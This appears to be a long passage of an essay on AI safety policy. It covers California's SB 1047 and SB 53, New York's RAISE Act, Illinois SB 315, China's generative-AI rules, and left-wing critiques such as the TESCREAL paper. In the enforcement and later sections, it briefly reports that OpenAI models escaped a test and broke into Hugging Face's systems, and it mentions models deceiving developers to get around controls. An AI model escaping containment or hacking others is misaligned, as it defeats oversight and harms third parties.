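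On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that four days earlier in Shenzhen, Xi had called for cooperation on safety and Trump had rejected global regulation of AI. Under MIRI's draft, Trump's refusal alone would prevent a halt.

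## American state laws and what they require

American states have passed AI laws that are far less demanding than a licensing system or a treaty. Opponents of the first big bill nevertheless predicted that it would send programmers to prison and end open-source AI (models whose weights anyone can download). The texts are public, so readers can compare these predictions with what legislators wrote.

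### California's vetoed bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses passed it that August. The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

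Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes by a largely unsupervised AI, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor had to check compliance every year, and companies had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

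No official had to approve a model. Wiener told a critic in Congress that he had avoided licensing because he considered it too invasive, although Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended it.

The customer checks came closest to surveillance. They applied to operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, which could in theory train a covered model in 12 days. When a customer used enough compute to train such a model, the operator had to record who the customer was, how it paid and why it wanted the compute. The operator also had to log the IP addresses from which the customer connected, keep records for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request. Banks collect similar information from people opening ordinary accounts, but these customers would have been organisations able to spend $100 million on one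 model.

The attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, that meant up to $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions, so a judge could probably have ordered a company to withdraw a model.

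### How the predictions compare with the text

The start-up accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Wiener called this "categorically false". The claim drew on an earlier draft of the bill, which required companies to certify their safety assessments under penalty of perjury. But Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury requires a deliberate lie, not just a wrong prediction.

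Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, made the point more carefully, writing on its podcast page that a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new regulator. That was a fair warning about the draft if the misrepresentation was deliberate. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, a16z added that executives would have to swear to guesses about unlikely disasters, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the documents useless. Legislators then removed the perjury clause, and the bill that passed contained no criminal penalty.

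Critics called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch", but the bill left the switch with the developer and gave the state no means of shutting down a model itself. a16z argued that hackers could exploit such a switch as they exploit backdoors in encryption. The final text required a shutdown capability only for training runs and for models the developer controlled, and a company can already switch off a model on its own servers. The objection would have been serious if the bill had required hidden code in every copy of a model.

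a16z was less convincing on start-ups. It argued that young companies routinely exceed the $100 million threshold, but its evidence was the amount they had raised from investors, which also pays for salaries, failed experiments and several models. It also named three existing models that had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations in training from scratch, but that limit applied only to fine-tuning a model already covered by the bill. Its historical comparison was better. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of "supercomputers" under limits that a modern smartphone would exceed.

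a16z was right about geography. Wiener maintained that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, but no such condition appears in the bill's definition of a developer. A court would have had to decide how far the law reached, and a16z expected a challenge under the constitutional doctrine that stops states from placing excessive burdens on interstate commerce.

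Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, made the opponents' best argument in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. She wrote that large companies would stop releasing their models openly if the law held them responsible for what strangers did with the copies. Small companies depend on those models because they can't afford to train their own. Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the duty to shut a model down ended once it left the developer's possession. He had also told a16z that people harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer under ordinary liability law.

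These replies don't fully answer Lofgren. The final bill required developers to assess how others might modify a model, including by removing its safeguards, and barred them from releasing it if the risk was unreasonable. In 2024, a determined user could remove the safeguards from any model whose weights were published. Once an open model became good enough to help someone build a weapon, its developer might have had no lawful way to publish it. Supporters would say that this was the purpose, but the bill would still have restricted publication, and a company unsure what "unreasonable" meant might have kept a harmless model private.

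The claim that the bill would end open-source AI was still a large exaggeration. Wiener noted in July 2024 that no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations, so the bill would not have covered any open model then available. It also did not hold developers responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Wiener had offered the bill's narrow scope as reassurance, but Newsom objected in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

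### What three states enacted

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation. The law, available in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), does not require customer checks, a shutdown capability or audits, and it does not ban the release of risky models.

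Each large developer must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents to which an AI contributes by giving expert help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping control. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally.

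*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind this design. Companies hold most of the expertise, so California trusts them to choose their own precautions but gives public bodies some means of checking their claims. The resulting evidence should help legislators decide whether stricter rules are necessary.

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was tougher than the final one. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment used revenue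 instead of compute to decide which developers count as large.

Illinois went further by requiring audits to check whether each company follows its own safety plan. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. The state's House had passed it unanimously, according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of industry lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

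| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who has the fullest duties? | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with revenue over $500 million | The same group | The same group |
| What must they publish? | A safety plan and a report on each new model | A safety plan and a report on each new model | A safety plan |
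| How fast must they report serious incidents? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audits | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 |
| Must officials approve a model? | No | No, but the company must file a disclosure statement first | No |

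California's attorney general can enforce the company duties in SB 53 only by suing for a fine, and the law gives no official the power to stop a model. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also publish basic information and report incidents, but the law's fines don't apply to them. Latham & Watkins notes that in Illinois the attorney general alone enforces the law, also through fines.

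New York has slightly more leverage because the RAISE Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it files a disclosure statement. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement covers the company's identity, contact details and, in some cases, ownership. The developer doesn't have to prove anything about the model in order to file.

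The heaviest duties in these laws fall on the largest companies, and a newcomer with little revenue escapes most of them. This is evidence against the theory that safety rules exist to protect large companies from competition. Companies influenced the laws mainly by weakening them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed late changes to SB 53 that cut the maximum fine from $10 million and added several exemptions. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protection. It now covers employees whose job involves managing the risk of serious incidents, whereas SB 1047 would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers.

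### The first year of enforcement

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the earliest known accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law demanded so little. He said a company could choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it was honest and kept to the plan. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group complained again in September, saying OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control.

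A more serious case came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not apply to the incident. Part of the reason is the statute's definitions, which require companies to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and a cyberattack only if it causes catastrophic harm. Companies must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The late amendments had limited some reporting categories to incidents that actually caused harm.

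SB 1047 had a broader definition. It required a report when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That might well have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Wiener told Pho that enacting the narrower law had been a mistake. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, had asked California to strengthen it.

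California also had powers outside SB 53. In late September, the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that Attorney General Rob Bonta had demanded information from OpenAI in a formal investigation. He sued the company in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a legal doctrine centuries older than AI. A critic worried about powerful officials therefore has to consider general laws too, since they may give officials broader powers than SB 53 does.

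### Federal attempts to override the states

Companies reasonably complain that separate state laws impose different requirements. The same incident might require a report within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, and other states can add further variations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means that three legislatures are making rules for almost every major developer in the world. A federal law could replace the state laws with one standard, which is known as pre-emption.

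Congress considered blocking state AI laws before it had agreed on a standard to replace them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed a court ruling or an act of Congress.

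The order did not stop the states, and Illinois passed its law seven months later. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for developers. At the start of December, California's SB 53 remained in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on January 1. The administration had also created a voluntary federal regime for frontier models. Crowell & Moring report that it left the compute threshold to the director of the National Security Agency, whose work is largely secret. Anyone who fears unaccountable power has more reason to worry about that arrangement than about a threshold published in a California statute, although companies can decline to take part in the federal regime.

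Supporters of pre-emption can point out that SB 53 already allows for a national standard. The law does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California may let companies meet its incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones. The law firm Davis Polk describes a similar option in New York.

### How China regulates generative AI

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees internet censorship, issued them with six other government bodies. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, sound or video to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. Developers who don't offer a service to the public are exempt.

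Companies must uphold "core socialist values". Their systems may not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. The same list bans terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, which many democracies also restrict. If a system produces illegal content, the company must stop it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also act against customers who use the service illegally, and report them.

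A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the government. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, companies should keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is asked from that bank. It should also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of acceptable questions, some of them about politics and history, so that companies don't block every sensitive subject.

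In practice, companies that file a model wait for officials to accept it before launching it to the public. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

| Question | The three American laws | China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do they control? | A few developers of very large models | Companies offering generative AI to the public, and through them their users |
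| What do the authorities watch? | Safety plans, risk summaries and serious incidents | What the systems produce, what data trained them, and illegal use by customers |
| Who decides, and can courts overrule them? | State officials, subject to independent courts | Government agencies, in a system where courts answer to the Communist Party |
| Can a later government undo them? | Yes, by passing an ordinary law | Officials can rewrite them, but voters cannot replace the government |
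| Do they restrict speech or research? | They require disclosures and forbid companies to mislead the public about safety | They ban political content but exempt research that isn't offered to the public |

China's rules and California's SB 53 both require companies to assess risks and give documents to the state, so those requirements alone don't make a law authoritarian. What the authorities look for and who can stop them matter more. Chinese officials assess whether a chatbot will say something politically unacceptable, and a company is unlikely to beat them in court. SB 53 gives officials no power to punish a company for the political views its chatbot expresses.

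### How the American powers could grow

The drift version of the charge depends on what these laws might become, and their coverage can grow without anyone deciding to expand it. Crowell & Moring cite forecasts that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will rise from a handful in 2026 to about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The $500 million revenue test will still exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, but SB 53 doesn't adjust it for inflation, so its real value will gradually fall.

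Some proposals would also have let officials widen a law by regulation, without a vote in the legislature. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute thresholds, with the approval of a nine-member board. An early draft of SB 53 let the attorney general redefine a "large developer", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law does not include that power. California's Department of Technology will recommend new definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

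New York offers a better example for critics. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers pay for the disclosure scheme and must file before they operate. An ambitious regulator might ask for more information in each filing, then start refusing filings it considered inadequate, until registration worked like a licence, much as filing does in China. New York's courts could intervene if a company were willing to sue its regulator. In 2014 the state's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the health board had exceeded its authority.

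New legislation is the most likely route to stricter requirements, because the sponsors openly want them. The lawmakers behind the three state laws have called on AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, under an agreement that outsiders would verify (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). Ziosi, Singer and colleagues also write that further measures should follow SB 53. Illinois could replace companies' own standards with state standards, and its auditors would already be in place to check compliance. Critics correctly predicted that the first law would lead to demands for stronger ones.

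These demands still concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The drift version predicts something worse, and California provides some evidence of a desire for censorship. In his reply to Lofgren, Wiener listed other AI bills he supported. One required large online platforms to block or label deceptive AI-generated content about elections, and another banned distributing deceptively altered campaign material. Both became law in 2024, but a federal judge struck them down in August 2025, one because it conflicted with a federal law protecting online platforms and the other because it violated the First Amendment.

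## The critique from the left and the TESCREAL paper

Critics on the left also treat AI safety as an ideology, but they usually want stricter government control of AI companies. Unlike Chau, who feared that safety advocates would give the state too much power, they fear that talk of safety helps private companies escape state control. The best-known version of their case is "The TESCREAL Bundle", which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google over a paper on the risks of large language models and now runs DAIR. Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist who came to consider the doctrine deeply harmful.

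The acronym joins seven movements. The definitions below follow Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay critical of the term.

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and create, or become, many new kinds of minds |
| Singularitarianism | Humans will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
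| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | A community founded by Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason and decide |
| Effective altruism | People should use reason and evidence to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

### From eugenics to superintelligence

Gebru and Torres argue that the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task, grew out of eugenics. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Its followers wanted to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. The second began in the 1990s,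 when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation.

Transhumanism connects the two waves. Globaia's digest of the paper dates the word to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom and Yudkowsky later took part in the Extropians' mailing list, and Gebru and Torres trace the overlapping membership from there to effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the old prejudices persisted. As evidence they cite offensive statements by leading figures, the movement's preoccupation with IQ, and its support for Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence many scholars condemn as racist.

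Gebru and Torres also compare the bundle to a religion with a heaven and a hell. In its heaven, superintelligence with the right values solves every human problem, and in its hell, superintelligence with the wrong values destroys humanity. They call these "two sides of the same coin", since both stories make superintelligence the most important thing in the world and its builders the people who matter most. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces AI's boosters and doomers to the same origins. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, quotes Torres as saying that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

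Gebru and Torres think both groups help concentrate power. They estimate that current and former billionaires, including Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, have put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle. A company that presents AGI as a safety problem can describe itself as humanity's protector while, in their words, "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability".

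Gebru and Torres's best argument doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test a system with a defined purpose against that purpose, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system meant to do everything. Anderljung and colleagues based their case for licensing on a very similar observation, the unexpected capabilities problem. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" rather than general-purpose ones. As a legal rule, that would probably prohibit ChatGPT, which makes it far stricter than anything California, New York or Illinois has enacted.

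### A demand for more regulation

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a recent version of the critique, argues that safety rules cover too little and calls for regulation that is accountable to Black communities. It points out that AI companies' safety frameworks require the company to act when a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or could escape control. Most of the frameworks, though not NVIDIA's or Cohere's, have no such requirement for racial discrimination, however widespread.

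California's SB 53 has the same gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers only large single incidents. Silva and Oduro cite a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. Even if such a system contributed to hundreds of deaths, they would occur one patient at a time and so fall outside the definition. The harm may still be illegal under discrimination laws, but legislators decided which harms deserved the new reporting duties.

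Torres goes much further than disclosure and supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan asks how anyone could enforce it without some threat of military force, which Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for accepting. Torres has also called for slowing or halting technological innovation in general. The necessity version of the authoritarian charge therefore applies no less strongly to Torres than to MIRI, which has at least published an enforcement plan that others can criticise.

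### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a narrower criticism from inside the field in *Democratising Risk* (December 2021). Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They consider research on catastrophes vital but object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which defines existential risk by how much future value humanity might lose and so builds utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions into the definition.

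Bostrom's view that permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe depends on such assumptions. Someone who wants their grandchildren to survive but doesn't care whether humanity colonises other stars need not accept it. Cremer and Kemp argue that a field that claims to speak for humanity should not rest on values most people don't hold, especially when those values suit elites who are adding to the risk.

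Cremer and Kemp also worried about funding. By their count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of it concerned existential risk. When so much funding comes from one foundation, its staff have great influence over which questions researchers study. Jones and Klemperer (2022) discussed the field's dependence on billionaires with Kemp in an interview for *Renewal*, a British left-wing journal, shortly after longtermists had set up a group to lobby the Labour Party. Cremer and Kemp recommend a wider range of approaches and deliberative democratic processes, in which citizens would help decide which risks are acceptable.

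Some effective altruists replied that most moral causes, including animal welfare, begin with an unrepresentative minority. That is a good defence of the minority's right to study and campaign, but it doesn't justify giving them binding power. The elected legislatures of three states voted on their AI laws, so Cremer and Kemp's objection has little force against those laws. It is much stronger against MIRI's draft treaty, under which two governments and a technical body would decide for everyone when superintelligence was safe enough to build.

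The objection also weakens when the danger is literal extinction, which almost nobody wants. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works on AI risk, still accepts the longtermist argument but no longer likes to use it in public. He writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that appeals to people thousands of years from now are needlessly roundabout if AI might kill everyone alive today within years.

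### What a common ancestry proves

Brennan's main reply to Gebru and Torres is that the bundle groups together people who disagree about almost every practical question. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Brennan grants that the two men share some unusual assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Similarly, a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. The label can therefore help an outsider follow the argument. But Brennan thinks Torres too often assumes that anyone who holds one of the ideas holds them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to the bundle.

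The TESCREAL paper lists Andreessen, Thiel and Tallinn among the bundle's billionaires, but knowing this would not help anyone predict how they would vote on an AI law. Andreessen's firm fought SB 1047, Thiel regards treaties to halt superintelligence as a path to a world state, and Tallinn has funded work on existential risk.

Even an accurate history of these ideas can't show that warnings about AI are false. Galton also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to measure racial bias in algorithms, and his eugenics doesn't discredit their results. The history can still suggest where to look for prejudice, but finding out whether it persists requires evidence about what people in the field believe and do now.

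Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of 2,182 papers on AI safety, only 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. In some of the papers they classified, researchers had found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English, but presented this as a matter of ethics even though the filters are a safety measure.

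This is good evidence of neglect but poor evidence of descent from eugenics, because two fields that had divided the work between them would produce similar numbers. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definition already assigns most research on social bias to ethics. The safety papers also neglected catastrophe, since only 28 of them dealt mainly with biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deception by AI systems or methods for controlling them.

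Much of the disagreement is about facts. Torres fears that longtermists will neglect climate change. Brennan replies that Toby Ord estimates a one in a thousand chance that climate change will cause human extinction, and that longtermists have more reason than other people to worry about a risk of that size. Longtermists give priority to AI because they think it is more likely to kill everyone. Torres could accept their whole moral theory, reject that judgment about AI, and still put climate change first.

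### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

In the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms. He had expected the two sides to accuse each other of stealing attention. Bristow and colleagues trace the resentment behind the calls to a belief among some ethics researchers that wealthy people fear extinction because it is the only harm from AI that would reach them too.

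Häggström's sharpest complaint is that Gebru and Torres maliciously shortened a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Hinton told *Rolling Stone* in 2023 that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. He added that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently", but Gebru and Torres left that part out. The cut makes Hinton sound indifferent to discrimination, though it doesn't prove malice. Silva and Oduro printed the same shortened version in November 2026.

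He describes three ways in which two camps might unite against the remaining one:

- Ethics and accelerationism against safety. In a public debate in June 2023, the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell and the accelerationist Yann LeCun jointly argued that AI poses no existential risk.
- Safety and accelerationism against ethics. Torres believes this is the real division, because safety researchers will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they can align it.
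- Ethics and safety against accelerationism. Häggström favours this alliance, since both camps want developers to be more careful.

He used to find Torres's view absurd but now concedes that it has some support. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement on the risk of extinction and then kept racing. Until about 2022, safety researchers also avoided calling for a slowdown because they feared looking like Luddites. MIRI's plan to lift its ban once researchers have solved alignment also supports Torres's view. But the ban would first shut down the leading companies' most important work, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it serves their power.

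Häggström also suggests that AI ethicists dismiss existential risk because they are used to seeing conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups and have trouble with a danger that would kill everyone equally. He calls this explanation speculative, and it has the same flaw as the TESCREAL argument, since it attributes an opponent's belief to the opponent's politics. He does better on the substance, where he sets out the case that AI could escape human control and observes that the ethicists who reject it rarely say which step is wrong.

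### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many ethics researchers say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the damage AI already does. The complaint became common in 2023, when the journal *Nature* called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* later disputed. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint into a formal argument so that they could test each step:

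1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, helps technology executives to dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI when they propose laws.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

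The conclusion follows from the two premises, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either is true. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing down dangers, as tobacco companies did. Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, so companies can't just ignore present harms. Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same year that he vetoed SB 1047. He later signed SB 53, which suggests that a governor can deal with both present and catastrophic risks.

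The paper is less convincing about companies' motives. It cites agreements that OpenAI allegedly used to stop employees from warning regulators as evidence that the company preferred silence to talk of distant dangers. But a company could easily silence its employees and still talk about distant dangers. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

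The second premise treats attention as a fixed quantity. Suppose the public has 100 units of attention for AI's dangers, with 60 going to ethics and 40 to safety. If safety's portion doubles to 80 and the total stays the same, ethics is left with 20. But if frightening news about AI also raises the total to 150, ethics gets 70, which is more than it had before. Häggström makes this point without the numbers and says that only evidence can settle which happens. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may help people today but do nothing to stop a future system from escaping control.

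The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

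Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The headlines about extinction did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Experiment | Change after headlines about extinction | Adjusted P-value |
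|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Only one of the seven ratings fell, in the second experiment. Its P-value was slightly above 0.05, and the drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

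Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But they measured opinions after a single reading, and the argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed is mainly about executives and legislators. Senators have limited time, so a hearing on rogue AI might still replace one on discrimination in hiring.

Publication counts offer partial evidence of whether safety has displaced ethics within institutions. In Silva and Oduro's sample, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking ethics papers, which rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. Ethics research did not shrink as safety research grew, although it might have grown faster without the competition.

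Extinction would also be a strange topic to choose for anyone who wanted to get the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best.

### The critique in 2026

By September 2026 the left's critique had moved from the origins of AI safety to the power of the people building AI. Maréchal's essay for Tech Policy Press, *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026), describes an "AI cult" that wants to replace democracy with rule by a few rich men over a permanent underclass. She calls this worldview technofascism and says its other main component is the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic school of thought. Until 2025 she considered such ideas too absurd to discuss, but she changed her mind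 because "the kooks are now in power". She builds on Gebru and Torres but reports that some colleagues in policy organisations dislike their acronym, TESCREAL, and she is happy to use other names.

Maréchal's main example is Elon Musk. His fortune exceeds $900 billion, and his company SpaceX sold shares to the public in June partly on the promise of AGI. She accuses him of trying to buy elections and of destroying aid programmes that saved lives. These are serious grounds for concern about unchecked power, whatever Musk believes about superintelligence. But we can learn little from them about people who fear superintelligence, many of whom want to stop companies like his from building it.

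Ethan Zuckerman made a gentler version of the critique in Prospect. He also uses the term TESCREAL critically, but he thinks both doomers and accelerationists are sincere. Maréchal treats the idea of imminent superintelligence as hype and describes the promised machines as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent. Warnings about AI don't depend on any of those properties. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face that summer only needed to get out of a test and find a weakness in another company's systems.

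## Peter Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Peter Thiel thinks restraining AI could do more harm than AI itself. Gebru and Torres list him among the billionaires behind the TESCREAL bundle. He co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, was the first outside investor in Facebook, and paid for much of JD Vance's rise to the vice presidency. Since 2024 he has explained his view in terms of the Antichrist, the false messiah and tyrant whom many Christians expect before the end of the world.

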